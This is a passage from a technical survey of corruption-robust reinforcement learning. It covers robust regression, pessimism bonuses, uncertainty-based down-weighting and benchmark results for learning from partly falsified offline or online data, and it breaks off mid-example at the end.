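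Standard TRPO failed on all six tasks under attack, and a factor of 64 did the most damage. The filtered version performed about as well as TRPO does on clean data, with or without the attack. In a separate run with a factor of 100, the cheetah learned to run backwards under TRPO but still learned to run forwards under the filtered version. On the humanoid task, TRPO still worked at factors of 1, 2 and 4, as the result for bounded rewards would suggest. The filter also caught more of the false data as the factor grew.

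These results are much better than the theory can guarantee, since the experiments had neither linear action values nor an exploratory reset distribution. But the attack was simple. It changed only rewards, and the large factors that defeated TRPO also made the false records easy to detect. The filter also differed from the one in the proof. It removed a fixed share of the records in each of four rounds, 2ε in total, so it required an upper bound on ε. It also has to find the main direction of variation among gradients with one entry per network parameter, which takes a lot of memory and time for large networks.

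### How far later work has narrowed the gap

Optimistic learners have since achieved an error linear in ε for bounded corruption in linear MDPs. Wei and colleagues express the policy gradient guarantee as regret of order √((1+C)T) and achieve √T + C without a reset distribution. If C = εT, the corruption adds √ε to the average suboptimality in the policy gradient bound and ε in theirs. However, their algorithm is computationally inefficient, and their adversary must act before each episode.

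The weighted regression of Ye and colleagues is more practical and handles an adversary that sees the action. Its corruption term averages dHε, which matches the lower bound in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*. With d = 20, H = 10 and ε = 0.0001, dHε is 0.02, compared with about 107 for d²·ε^(1/7). It needs no reset distribution, but it requires knowing C, and its error grows with d.

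Policy optimization can reach suboptimality of order ε against a weak adversary that changes only rewards. The tabular algorithm in *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* has regret of order √T on the observed losses. Switching to the true losses adds at most 2C, where C adds up the largest change at each step. If the adversary fully corrupts 1 per cent of 10-step episodes, the bound on average suboptimality approaches 0.2, out of a possible 10, as the number of episodes grows. The proof does not cover false next states or an adversary that sees the action before choosing the corruption.

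If the true rewards are only assumed to have finite variance, no method can avoid an error of order √ε in the estimated action values. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* proves this and gives an algorithm whose error has the same dependence on ε. For example, a reward that is 10 in 1 per cent of cases and 0 otherwise has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of about 1. An adversary that controls 1 per cent of the data can make a reward that is always 0 look the same. A learner that has to choose between this action and a safe one that earns 0.05 can't tell which of the two rewards is the true one, so it loses about 0.05 in one of the two cases. The target for FPG in this setting is therefore √ε, or 0.1 at ε = 0.01, instead of ε.

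FPG would reach that rate if its regression had a mean squared error of order ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove this bound for SEVER when the loss is strongly convex, which for linear regression means that the data cover every feature direction. Maity and Mitra also achieve it for evaluating a fixed policy, by dividing past data into groups and taking the median of the group averages. Their adversary can falsify only rewards, and only at random times, and their error bound grows when some feature directions are rare. Neither result covers a strong adversary when the only assumption on coverage is that κ is finite, so the best rate for FPG's original setting remains open.

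## Robust regression and pessimism on a fixed dataset

A policy gradient learner can collect new episodes after a bad update, but an offline learner must compute every estimate from the same partly corrupted dataset. It can limit the effect of corrupted records by estimating values with robust regression, and it can lower its value estimates for actions that the data hardly cover. Zhang and colleagues do both in robust least-squares value iteration (R-LSVI), their algorithm in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

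### The algorithm line by line

The learner starts with N transitions (s,a,r,s′), of which up to εN are corrupted. It also has a robust regression routine and a pessimism bonus Γ_h(s,a) for each step h. The learner subtracts this bonus, although the name comes from online learning, where the bonus is added.

1. Divide the records at random into H subsets of N/H records, one for each step.
2. Set V̂_{H+1} to 0, because no reward follows the last step. Then carry out lines 3 to 5 for h = H, H−1, …, 1.
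3. Give each record in subset h the target y = r + V̂_{h+1}(s′). Use the robust routine to fit weights ŵ_h that predict y from the features φ(s,a).
4. Set Q̂_h(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀŵ_h − Γ_h(s,a), clipped to the possible range from 0 to H−h+1.
5. Let the policy π̂_h choose the action with the largest Q̂_h(s,a), and let V̂_h(s) be that largest value.

In the van example, the step 2 regression estimates a value of 1 for an on-time arrival and 0.5 for a late one. Each back-road record in the step 1 regression has a target of 1 or 0.5, depending on whether the van arrived on time, and these targets average 0.9. If the adversary changes "on time" to "late" in a record, its target falls from 1 to 0.5. A false next state therefore affects the regression in the same way as a false reward.

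Regression suits this task because the average target in a linear MDP is linear in φ for any V̂_{h+1}. Targets vary around that average with a standard deviation of at most σ + H/2. The σ term comes from reward noise, and the H/2 term comes from the random next state, whose value lies between 0 and H.

The random split is possible because Zhang and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities are the same at every step, so any record can be used for any step. The split lets the proof treat V̂_{h+1} as independent of the records in subset h, which avoids the extra factor of √d typical of online proofs. But each regression then uses only N/H records, and Zhang and colleagues note that a practical implementation can skip the split. If the learner does split the data, the order should be random, because with a fixed order the adversary could put all its false records into one subset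 and raise the false share there to Hε.

### What the regression oracle guarantees

Zhang and colleagues do not specify the regression routine. They assume an oracle, meaning any routine that satisfies two stated guarantees. Suppose it receives n records with feature vectors x of length at most 1. The clean targets equal xᵀw* plus noise of standard deviation γ, and the adversary has replaced a share ε of the records. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the oracle's weights ŵ satisfy the following:

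- **With uniform coverage ξ:** ‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ γ·√(poly(d)/n)/ξ + γε/ξ.
- **With any coverage:** the average of (xᵀ(ŵ − w*))² over the clean data distribution is at most γ²·poly(d)/n + γ²ε.

Here poly(d) is some polynomial in d. The bound for uniform coverage limits the error in every direction, while the other bound limits only an average of the error.

The tabular case shows where the ε terms come from. If a state-action pair makes up a share p of the data, the adversary can falsify a fraction ε/p of the pair's records and move its estimate by about γε/p. For the rarest pair, p = ξ, so the estimate moves by about γε/ξ. The average squared error can reach γ²ε because, as in the policy gradient regression, the adversary can replace every record of a pair that makes up a share ε of the data.

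When rewards lie between 0 and 1, ordinary least squares meets both guarantees. A special routine is needed only if false rewards can be arbitrarily large, and whether one exists depends on the features. *Robust Linear Regression* (Bakshi and Prasad, 2020) proves that no estimator works for every feature distribution with bounded covariance, even if the true records lie exactly on a line. For example, if a share ε of the records contains all the information about some direction, the adversary can replace those records.

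Bakshi and Prasad therefore require the features to be hypercontractive, which means that in every direction the k-th moment is at most a constant times the variance raised to the power k/2. The root-mean-square prediction error is then of order ε^(1−1/k) if the noise is independent of the features, and ε^(1−2/k) if it is not. Both rates are optimal. The second applies to value iteration, where the noise depends on the features because some actions have less predictable outcomes than others. With k = 4, this gives a squared error of order ε, as the oracle assumption requires. But tabular features satisfy the condition only with a constant that grows as state-action pairs become rarer. For a pair with 1 per cent of the data, the fourth moment is about 100 times the square of the variance.

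*Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2020) gives a more practical routine. It removes records with outlying feature vectors and then applies Huber regression, which penalizes large residuals linearly instead of quadratically. The estimation error is nearly linear in ε for Gaussian features with a known covariance. If the covariance is unknown but within a factor of 2 of the identity, the estimation error is of order √ε.

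Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression*, give evidence that this loss is hard to avoid by proving that a broad class of efficient algorithms cannot get the error below order √ε when the covariance is unknown, unless they use roughly d² records. With unlimited data and computing time, the error can fall to order ε but no further. According to *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026), the best trade-off between data, error and running time is still unknown even for Gaussian features. R-LSVI can use any improved regression routine without other changes.

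### Uniform coverage makes the bonus unnecessary

If the data cover every feature direction, the learner can set the bonus to 0. Because feature vectors have length at most 1, the error in any action value is at most ‖ŵ_h − w*_h‖. The final policy's suboptimality is at most 2H times the largest such error over all steps. Zhang and colleagues obtain the bound

(σ + H)·√(H³·poly(d)/(ξ²N)) + (σ + H)·H²ε/ξ,

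apart from constants and logarithms.

The sampling term shrinks as 1/√N, but the corruption term does not depend on N. When the reward noise σ is at most of order H, the corruption term is of order H³ε/ξ. This is somewhat loose in the horizon H, because the same steps yield H²ε/ξ if false records make up about a fraction ε of each subset after the random split. The extra factor of H would be enough to cover a split that put all the false records in one subset.

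The floor depends on the number of features, d, through ξ. The eigenvalues of the feature covariance matrix sum to the average squared length of the feature vectors, which is at most 1, so the smallest of the d eigenvalues is at most 1/d. With the best possible coverage, ξ = 1/d and the floor is H³dε, which is H² times the dHε lower bound.

As in the lower bound, ε must be smaller than ξ, or the adversary can replace all the data on the least covered direction. If false rewards are unbounded, even ε = ξ/2 is too large in the tabular case, because the adversary can then falsify half the records of the rarest state-action pair and the learner can't tell which half.

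The bound becomes uninformative well before ε reaches ξ. With d = 20, H = 10 and ideal coverage, ξ is 0.05 and the floor is 20,000ε, ignoring constants. No policy can fall short of the optimal value by more than 10, so the bound is informative only if fewer than one record in 2,000 is corrupted.

With uniform coverage, the algorithm does not need ε or ξ as an input, as long as the regression routine does not need them. If the dataset covers only some situations, the algorithm needs a bonus, which requires ε to calculate.

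### Partial coverage and the pessimism bonus

Without uniform coverage, only the oracle's bound on the average error remains. A pair with 1 per cent of the data can have a squared error 100 times the average, so the learner has to allow for larger errors where the data are thin. To measure how thin they are, R-LSVI uses the matrix

Λ_h = (3/5)·(average of φφᵀ over subset h + (ε + λ)I),

where I is the identity matrix and λ is of order dH/N, apart from logarithms. The bonus is

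Γ_h(s,a) = [(σ + H + 2H√d)·√ε + terms that shrink as 1/√N] · √(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ),

up to a constant. With plenty of data and σ at most of order H, this is about H√(dε)·√(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ).

The adversary can change states and actions too, so it can distort the learner's estimate of coverage. It can lower the average of φφᵀ by up to ε in some direction by replacing true records, and the ε inside Λ_h compensates for that. It can also invent records that make an uncovered direction look covered. The term 2H√(dε) makes the bonus large enough to allow for this, and it contains √d because the true weight vector can have length up to H√d.

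The bonus must be at least as large as the error at every state-action pair, even those that no good policy visits, because the learned policy tends to favour pairs with overestimated values.

When the bonus is large enough, the loss relative to a comparator policy π̃ is at most twice the sum of the bonuses that π̃ would meet along its path. Under the data distribution, φᵀΣ_ν⁻¹φ averages d, where Σ_ν is the feature covariance matrix. Under π̃ the average is at most κ times larger, where κ is the relative condition number. Zhang and colleagues use this to show that √(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ) averages at most √(5dκ) along π̃'s path. For σ at most of order H, the suboptimality is of order

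H^2.5·√κ·poly(d)/√N + H²d·√(κε).

The error floor is H²d√(κε). With d = 20, H = 10 and κ = 1, it falls below the largest possible loss of 10 only if fewer than one record in 40,000 is corrupted. Ye and colleagues later gave uncertain records less weight, which replaced √ε with ε under a different corruption model.

*Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* questions the sampling term, noting that the oracle's squared error falls as 1/n only with a hidden constant that grows as the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix approaches 0. Without that constant, the general rate is 1/√n, and the sampling term would shrink only as N^(−1/4). This matters most when there are more features than records. For clean data with bounded features, Zhang and colleagues prove a 1/√N bound that does not depend on the smallest eigenvalue. Their bound is for ridge regression, a form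 of least squares that penalises large weights.

### Why the learner has to know ε

In a one-step tabular problem, the corruption part of the bonus is √(ε/ν), up to constants, where ν is the pair's share of the data. Suppose the van firm's log has the highway on 94 per cent of mornings, with an average reward of 0.8, and the back road on 5 per cent, with an average reward of 0.9. The adversary invented the other 1 per cent, all trips on a third route with a reward of 1.

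If the learner knows that ε = 0.01, the third route's bonus is √(0.01/0.01) = 1 and its score is 0. The back road scores 0.45 and the highway 0.70, so the learner takes the highway. If it assumes ε = 0.0001, the third route's bonus is 0.1 and its score is 0.90. The back road scores 0.86 and the highway 0.79, so the learner takes the third route, which no van has ever taken.

Assuming too large a value of ε is safer but raises the floor, which grows with the square root of the assumed ε. An estimate four times too high doubles it. Zhang and colleagues prove that under partial coverage, every algorithm needs to know ε.

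### Any covered policy can be the comparator

The learner never uses the comparator π̃. The argument that bounds the loss from pessimism on clean data works for any policy, not only the best one, so the guarantee holds for every policy at once, with a separate κ for each.

A worse comparator can therefore give a better guarantee. In the original log, where 95 per cent of trips took the highway and 5 per cent took the back road, twice the bonus at ε = 0.01 is about 0.21 for the highway and 0.89 for the back road. Comparing with the highway guarantees a reward of at least 0.8 − 0.21 = 0.59, while comparing with the back road guarantees only 0.01.

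Jin and colleagues introduced pessimistic value iteration for clean data and measured suboptimality only against the best policy. Their first result for linear MDPs also assumed that the data covered every direction. A later version of their work relaxed this assumption at about the same time as Zhang and colleagues.

### Two shapes of bonus

Lykouris and colleagues had already designed a corruption bonus for online learning in linear MDPs. If Λ is the average of φφᵀ plus a little regularisation, the two bonuses have the following forms, without constants and factors of d:

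- **Linear bonus (Lykouris and colleagues):** Hε·√(φᵀΛ⁻²φ)
- **Square-root bonus (Zhang and colleagues):** H√ε·√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

Both bound the same error. Suppose the adversary changes rewards and next states within their normal range, but not the states or actions. The estimate for a state-action pair with features φ then moves by φᵀΛ⁻¹ times the average of φ_iΔ_i, where Δ_i is the change in record i's target. At most a fraction ε of the Δ_i are nonzero, and each has size at most 2H.

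The linear bonus comes from adding up the lengths of the vectors φ_iΔ_i, which gives at most 2Hε. This bound allows for every false record pointing in the direction where Λ is smallest, but few records point there, so it can be far too large. The square-root bonus comes from measuring the average of φ_iΔ_i with Λ⁻¹, which accounts for how much data each direction contains. The same argument limits the effect of corruption on ordinary least squares to √C in the online setting.

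In the tabular case, the linear bonus is Hε/ν and the square-root bonus is H√(ε/ν). They are equal when ν = ε. With ε = 0.01, a pair with 5 per cent of the data (ν = 0.05) has a linear bonus of 0.2H and a square-root bonus of 0.45H, so the linear bonus is better. For a pair with 0.01 per cent of the data (ν = 0.0001), the bonuses are 100H and 10H, both larger than H, the maximum possible error in a value.

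Zhang and colleagues compared the bonuses in a simulation with one million records, ε = 0.01, H = 1 and three-dimensional features. The covariance matrix had eigenvalues 1, 1 and λ_min, and they lowered λ_min to worsen coverage. They averaged each bonus over 1,000 test points from the same distribution as the data. They also calculated the largest error that an adversary could cause with bounded changes to 1 per cent of the targets.

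With good coverage, the linear bonus was only slightly above the largest possible error, and the square-root bonus was further above it. As λ_min fell, the linear bonus rose rapidly, while the square-root bonus and the largest possible error stayed bounded.

These curves follow from the formulas. Over the test points, φᵀΛ⁻¹φ averages 3, the number of features, whatever λ_min is. The root-mean-square size of the square-root bonus is therefore always about 0.1 × √3 = 0.17. For the linear bonus it is 0.01 × √(2 + 1/λ_min), which is 0.017 when λ_min is 1, 0.10 when it is 0.01, and 1.0 when it is 0.0001. The two sizes are equal when λ_min is about 0.003.

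More data can even make the linear bonus worse. In a direction with no records, it reaches HNε/λ, where λ is now the regularisation added to the sum of φφᵀ. With λ = 1, as in the simulation, this is 10,000, and it doubles whenever N doubles. The square-root bonus in R-LSVI cannot grow in this way because the ε inside Λ_h keeps √ε·√(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ) below about 1.3 in every direction.

The simulation is limited because its test points came from the same distribution as the data. For a comparator that visits the thin direction more often than the data do, the average bonus would be larger by a factor of up to √κ.

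The square-root bonus also helps online. With the linear bonus, the algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues can handle a corruption fraction of order T^(−3/4) in linear MDPs. Zhang and colleagues calculate that their bonus raises this to T^(−1/2), the same order as in the tabular setting. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, this increases the number of corrupted episodes the algorithm can handle from about 32 to 1,000.

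### When the better route is rare

Suppose the firm has a log of 100,000 mornings and ε = 0.001, so the adversary can falsify 100 records. Rewards are 0 or 1, and the back road is the better route. The adversary changes 100 back-road rewards from 1 to 0. The loss columns below show how much better the back road can be while the learner still chooses the highway, ignoring sampling error. The last column is the one-step guarantee for the square-root bonus, 2√(ε/ν).

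| Back road's share of the log | Loss without a bonus | Loss with linear bonus | Loss with square-root bonus | Guarantee with square-root bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.089 |
| 20% | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.040 | 0.141 |
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.077 | 0.200 |
| 5% | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.129 | 0.283 |
| 1% | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.384 | 0.632 |

In the bottom row, the back road has 1,000 records, and the 100 false zeros lower its average by 0.1. The linear bonus subtracts another 0.1 from the back road but only 0.001 from the highway, so the learner can choose the highway even when the back road is better by up to 0.199. The square-root bonus subtracts 0.316 from the back road and 0.032 from the highway, which raises the possible loss to 0.384.

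The guarantee grows only about sevenfold from the top row to the bottom, while the actual worst loss with the same bonus grows almost 200-fold. With an even split, both routes have the same bonus, so the bonuses cancel when the learner compares the scores. The guarantee does not account for this, so it is very loose when coverage is good.

A learner without a bonus does at least as well as the others in every row, but only because the rare route is better in these examples. Suppose instead that the route with 1 per cent of the records is worse, and the adversary changes 100 of its rewards from 0 to 1. Without a bonus, the learner can lose almost 0.1 by choosing that route. With the linear bonus it loses at most about 0.001, and with the square-root bonus it never chooses that route. If the log contains many rare routes, the adversary can make any one of them look best, so a learner without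 pessimism may lose 0.1 even when the log covers the best route well.

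## Down-weighting uncertain samples and using sparsity in offline learning

The error of robust value iteration grows with √ε on a dataset with partial coverage. Online learners had already achieved an error linear in the corruption by giving less weight to samples of uncertain actions. Ye and colleagues (2023) adapted these weights to fixed datasets, where they are harder to set.

### Weights that depend on each other

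As in online learning, a record with uncertainty u gets the weight min(1, α/u) for a threshold α. For linear functions, u = √(xᵀΛ⁻¹x), where Λ is the weighted sum of xxᵀ over the data plus λ times the identity.

An online learner builds Λ from earlier rounds, whose weights it has already set. Offline, Λ includes every record, so each weight depends on all the others. Weighting the records one at a time in an arbitrary order would avoid this, but the first few would get low weights just for coming first, even if the dataset held thousands of similar records.

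Ye and colleagues instead compute the weights iteratively. The learner starts with every weight at 1, computes the uncertainties, and resets each weight to min(1, α/u). It repeats this with the new weights and stops after a round in which no weight falls by more than half.

Lower weights shrink Λ, which raises the uncertainties and lowers the weights further. The weights therefore never rise, and they converge because they can't fall below a fixed positive level. The proof doesn't include a bound on the number of rounds, but it can be bounded as follows. If no weight falls by more than a factor of ρ in one round, Λ shrinks by at most a factor of ρ and the uncertainties grow by at most a factor of √ρ, so no weight falls by more than a factor of √ρ in the next round. After a 10,000-fold drop in the first round, later drops are at most 100-fold, 10-fold, 3.2-fold and 1.8-fold, so the iteration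 stops within five rounds.

Suppose a van firm's log has 99 highway mornings and 3 back-road mornings, with features (1,0) and (0,1). Let λ = 1 and α = 0.1. In the first round, the entries of Λ are 1 + 99 = 100 for the highway and 1 + 3 = 4 for the back road. In the second round, each back-road morning has weight 0.2, so the back-road entry is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6.

| Round | Highway uncertainty | Highway weight | Back-road uncertainty | Back-road weight | Largest drop |
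|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.200 | 5-fold |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.126 | 1.6-fold |

The iteration stops after the second round. If it continued, the back-road weight would settle at 0.116.

The learner doesn't need the exact limit. As in online learning, if each record's weight times its uncertainty is at most α, a total corruption of ζ adds at most order αζ to the confidence radius. The stopping rule guarantees only that this product is at most 2α, which doubles the bound and changes the final result by a constant factor. The rule also keeps the weights from falling lower than necessary and wasting good data.

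In the example, a total corruption of 10 adds at most about 1.1 to the confidence radius, compared with a general bound of √10, or about 3.2, for ordinary least squares. The highway's penalty for corruption, which is this added amount times the route's uncertainty, falls from 0.32 to 0.11. This is close to the error that corruption can actually cause, since ten false rewards can move the highway's average by about 0.1. The back road's penalty falls from 1.6 to 0.9, still enough to rule it out in most cases.

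### What CR-PEVI guarantees

Ye and colleagues combine these weights with pessimism in CR-PEVI (corruption-robust pessimistic value iteration). The algorithm follows the same backward recursion as R-LSVI, but at each step it runs the weight iteration and then fits a weighted regression. The function class need not be linear, but it must contain the true Bellman update of any next-step value function.

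For a linear MDP with d features, n episodes of H steps and a total reward of at most 1 per episode, the suboptimality is of order

H·√(d³/n) + dζ/n,

ignoring logarithms. The corruption term matches the lower bound that Ye and colleagues prove. The result depends on the following assumptions:

- The learner knows ζ, which it uses to set the threshold α.
- The adversary corrupts rewards and next states during data collection, so it can't invent visits to other state-action pairs.
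- The dataset is well explored. For any two candidate value functions f and f′, the average of (f − f′)² over the data is at least C times its largest value anywhere.

For linear functions, C can be the uniform coverage ξ. The corruption term is ζ/(nC) in general, and becomes dζ/n only if C is of order 1/d, which is the best possible coverage. Even when the collection policy covers the features this well, Ye and colleagues need on the order of d² independent episodes to prove that the dataset does too. With the constants in their proof, this is about 270,000 episodes for d = 20 and a 5 per cent chance of failure.

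The third assumption matters when comparing CR-PEVI with the earlier √ε result. The √ε appears only in Zhang and colleagues' bound for partial coverage. A well-explored dataset has uniform coverage, for which their bound was already linear in ε. With ideal coverage and returns scaled to at most 1, that bound is of order H²dε. Setting ε = ζ/(nH) turns the corruption term of CR-PEVI into Hdε. CR-PEVI therefore improves on the uniform-coverage bound by a factor of H, but for a different adversary.

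The weights also matter less on well-explored data than one would expect from the algorithm. The proof shows that they all stay at 1 until ζ exceeds about H√(dn), which is also where the corruption term overtakes the sampling term. With d = 20, H = 10 and a million episodes, this threshold is a total corruption of about 45,000, ignoring constants. The sampling term is about 0.9 in this case, while the maximum return is 1.

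For partial coverage, Ye and colleagues prove a separate bound whose corruption term is ζ/n times a coverage coefficient, which measures how uncertain the best policy's state-action pairs are after weighting. In a one-step tabular problem, this coefficient is at most 1/ν if the best action makes up a share ν of the data. In a log of 10,000 mornings with ζ = 100 and the back road taken on 5 per cent of them, the term is at most 100/500 = 0.2, while √(ε/ν) is 0.45. The weights therefore replace √ε with ε in this case. When actions share features, the coefficient depends on the final weights and therefore on ζ, and they bound it only for well-explored data.

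### When there are more features than records

All these bounds grow with d, so they are useless when a dataset has more features than records. In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues study linear MDPs in which only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions. The learner knows s but not which features matter. Each feature lies between −1 and 1, and the adversary may rewrite a fraction ε of the N trajectories.

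With uniform coverage, value iteration needs a sparse robust regression but no penalty, and its error floor is of order H³s√ε/ξ. In this scaling, ξ need not shrink as d grows. For example, ξ is 1 if the features are independent random signs.

The bound of Zhang and colleagues becomes √d·ε/ξ in the same scaling, without powers of H. It requires more records than features. With enough records, it is the smaller of the two bounds unless ε exceeds s²/d, which is 2.5 per cent when s = 5 and d = 1,000. Tran and colleagues suspect that their regression error of s√ε can be improved. Their comparison table lists CR-PEVI's bound as H³√d·ε/ξ, which differs in form and scaling from the dζ/n that Ye and colleagues prove.

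Partial coverage is harder because value iteration then needs a penalty. The fitted weight vector uses s features and the true one uses s, so the error between them involves at most 2s features. If these features were known, the penalty could depend on them alone. Since they aren't, a penalty that is safe at every state-action pair must cover the worst set of 2s features at each one.

Suppose d = 1,000 and s = 5, and every state-action pair has 10 randomly chosen nonzero features, each equal to 1 or −1 at random. Each feature is then nonzero in 1 per cent of the data. The penalty is proportional to √(x_SᵀΣ⁻¹x_S), where x_S keeps only the features in a set S and Σ is the covariance matrix, here 0.01 times the identity. For any fixed set of 10 features, the expression under the root averages 10 × 0.01/0.01 = 10. The worst set for a given pair is its 10 nonzero features, which gives 10/0.01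 = 1,000. Using the worst set at each pair instead of a fixed set therefore raises the typical penalty factor from about 3.2 to 31.6, which is √d, even though the data cover the best policy perfectly.

Tran and colleagues analyse an example with a much smaller relative gap. With features that are 0 or 1 with equal probability and a covariance matrix of λ times the identity, the squared factor only doubles, from s/λ to 2s/λ. Such examples show that the standard guarantee for pessimistic value iteration weakens, but not that the algorithm itself must fail.

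### Pessimism about one policy at a time

Value iteration needs a safe penalty everywhere because it chooses its policy only after computing the estimates. Tran and colleagues avoid this requirement with an actor-critic method, which alternates between updating a policy (the actor) and estimating that policy's value (the critic).

The method first fixes the actor's policy. The critic then searches all sparse value functions that agree with the robust regression to within a set margin at each step, and selects the one that gives the policy the lowest value at the start of an episode. The policy's true value function is very likely among the candidates, in which case the lowest value does not exceed the true one. Only this starting value has to be pessimistic, so the values of individual state-action pairs may still be overestimated.

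The actor then uses the critic's estimates to update its policy as in natural policy gradient, but every round uses the same dataset.

With the statistically best regression, the suboptimality is of order

H³·√κ·s^(3/4)/N^(1/4) + H³·√(κsε),

ignoring logarithms and a smaller term. The relative condition number κ compares the best policy with the data only in directions that involve at most 2s features. The number of features d appears only in logarithms, but the sampling term falls slowly, and halving it takes 16 times as many trajectories.

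The best regression is impractical because it has to search over sets of features, and there are about 8 trillion ways to choose 5 relevant features from 1,000. A polynomial-time alternative has a squared error of order √ε instead of ε, which raises the floor to H³√(κs)·ε^(1/4). Ignoring constants, with H = 10, s = 5 and κ = 1, the floor under the best regression is below the largest possible loss of 10 only if fewer than one trajectory in 50,000 is corrupt. With the polynomial-time regression, the limit is one in 2.5 billion.

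Even with the efficient regression, the whole method isn't efficient, because the critic must find a value function with at most s nonzero weights at each step, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for this without further assumptions on the data. Dropping the limit on nonzero weights would bring back a factor of √(κd).

### Benchmarks with neural networks

Ye and colleagues tested a neural-network version of their weights on D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets. They used three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, and corrupted the rewards or next states of 10 to 30 per cent of transitions. Their method, UWMSG, trains ten networks to estimate action values and gives less weight to transitions for which the estimates vary more. Over ten random seeds, its average return was 2,213, compared with 1,084 for MSG, the same method without the weights.

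These are raw returns, and HalfCheetah accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain. On the other two robots, the weights raised the average by 53 per cent. The weights weren't always necessary. With random rewards on HalfCheetah, the unweighted method SAC-N scored 7,358 and UWMSG scored 7,300.

In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) also corrupted states and actions. They started from implicit Q-learning (IQL), which imitates the actions in the dataset and gives more weight to those with higher estimated value. Assuming that IQL has the correct value function, they proved that corruption adds an error of order √(ζ/N) for N transitions.

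False next states harmed performance most in practice, because they occasionally produce extreme regression targets. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the squared loss with the Huber loss. Their robust version, RIQL, also normalises the states and uses a low quantile of several value estimates. When the next states in 30 per cent of transitions were randomly changed, RIQL raised the Hopper score from 1.3 to 51.5, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

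*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) changes the optimiser. To update the value network, the method moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. This favours solutions whose loss stays low under small changes to the parameters. Xu and Chen corrupted 30 per cent of the data, either in the states alone or in the states, actions and rewards.

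The table gives average scores over the three robots. The 2023 and 2025 rows cover different mixtures of attacks, so they are not directly comparable.

| Study | Change | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | IQL to RIQL | 43.6 to 60.0 | 33.1 to 56.2 |
| Xu and Chen | IQL with sharpness-aware updates | 34.5 to 44.4 | 22.5 to 36.0 |
| Xu and Chen | RIQL with sharpness-aware updates | 34.0 to 39.5 | 38.2 to 40.1 |

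The sharpness-aware updates improved IQL in all 12 tests but made RIQL worse in 4 of them. On Hopper with adversarial changes to all three elements, RIQL fell from 60.4 to 49.8. Each result is an average over only three seeds, and the scores vary between studies. For RIQL on Hopper with random changes to 30 per cent of the states, Yang and colleagues report 62.4, while Xu and Chen report 44.1. That difference is larger than most of the improvements in the 2025 study.

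### Repairing data and newer tests

Down-weighting can at best remove the influence of false records, and removing them may not be enough. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, deleted exactly the corrupted records from three D4RL datasets and found that existing algorithms did not fully regain the scores they had reached on clean data. The shortfall was larger with only a tenth of the data. Their method detects corrupted records with a diffusion model, a type of model that learns to remove noise. It then trains a second model on the records that appear clean and repairs the others with that model before learning begins.

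The Robust Decision Transformer, the method in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024), treats a trajectory as a sequence to predict and also corrects suspect data during training. Liu and colleagues found that such sequence models fail if someone deletes records from the middle of a trajectory.

*Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) also applies weighting to larger robot policies, giving less weight to records in which the outcome is hard to match to the action. Under combined corruption, ordinary fine-tuning lost 12.9 percentage points on the LIBERO benchmark and 17.8 on RoboCasa, while the weighted version lost 6.8 and 9.8. These weights depend on the recorded outcomes, whereas the theoretical weights of Ye and colleagues depend only on states and actions. An adversary who knows the weighting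 rule could therefore try to make false outcomes look typical.

*Drift Q-Learning* (2026) uses OGBench, a newer benchmark, and replaces 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the actions with random ones during data collection. Its method did best at every level on a task with a cube. On a maze task, an older method, ReBRAC, did better at 20 and 30 per cent but fell behind at 40. If the robot carried out the random actions, the records are accurate, so the test measures tolerance of poor data rather than false data.

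### Which assumptions the tests break

The guarantee for CR-PEVI is vacuous at the corruption levels used in the D4RL tests. In episodes of 1,000 steps with 20 per cent of the steps fully corrupted, ζ/n is 200, while the return in the theory is at most 1. The networks also may not satisfy the condition on Bellman updates, and the data are not guaranteed to be well explored, since most of the datasets contain whatever another learner happened to visit during its training.

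The experiments corrupt the dataset after it is collected, whereas the theory for CR-PEVI assumes corruption during collection. That theory does not cover attacks on states and actions. UWMSG also computes its weights in a single pass instead of iterating.

In other respects, the tests use weaker attacks than the theory allows. Even the adversarial attacks of Ye and colleagues corrupt randomly chosen records, and the adversary controls only how those records are changed. Such an attack can't concentrate its whole corruption budget on one rare state-action pair, as the attacks in the lower bounds do.

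Ye and colleagues also replace the known ζ with a setting that they tune separately for each task and attack. Xu and Chen use different step lengths for different robots and attacks. Someone with only a corrupted log and no clean simulator has no reliable score for choosing these settings.

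## When the amount of corruption is unknown

Most of the methods so far take the corruption fraction ε or the total corruption C as an input, but practitioners rarely know either number. An upper bound is enough, though a loose one raises the error. A better method would do well at every level of corruption without knowing the level. Whether such a method exists depends on how well the data cover the actions and, for online learners, on whether the adversary sees each action before corrupting its reward.

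### One dataset with two explanations

Zhang and colleagues prove that an offline learner without full coverage can't adapt to an unknown ε. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 samples from a one-step problem with two actions. Action 1 has 500 samples, all with a reward of 1. Action 2 has the other 9,500, and its rewards average 0.5. Two different worlds could have produced this dataset:

- **Clean world:** Action 1 really pays 1, and nobody changed the data.
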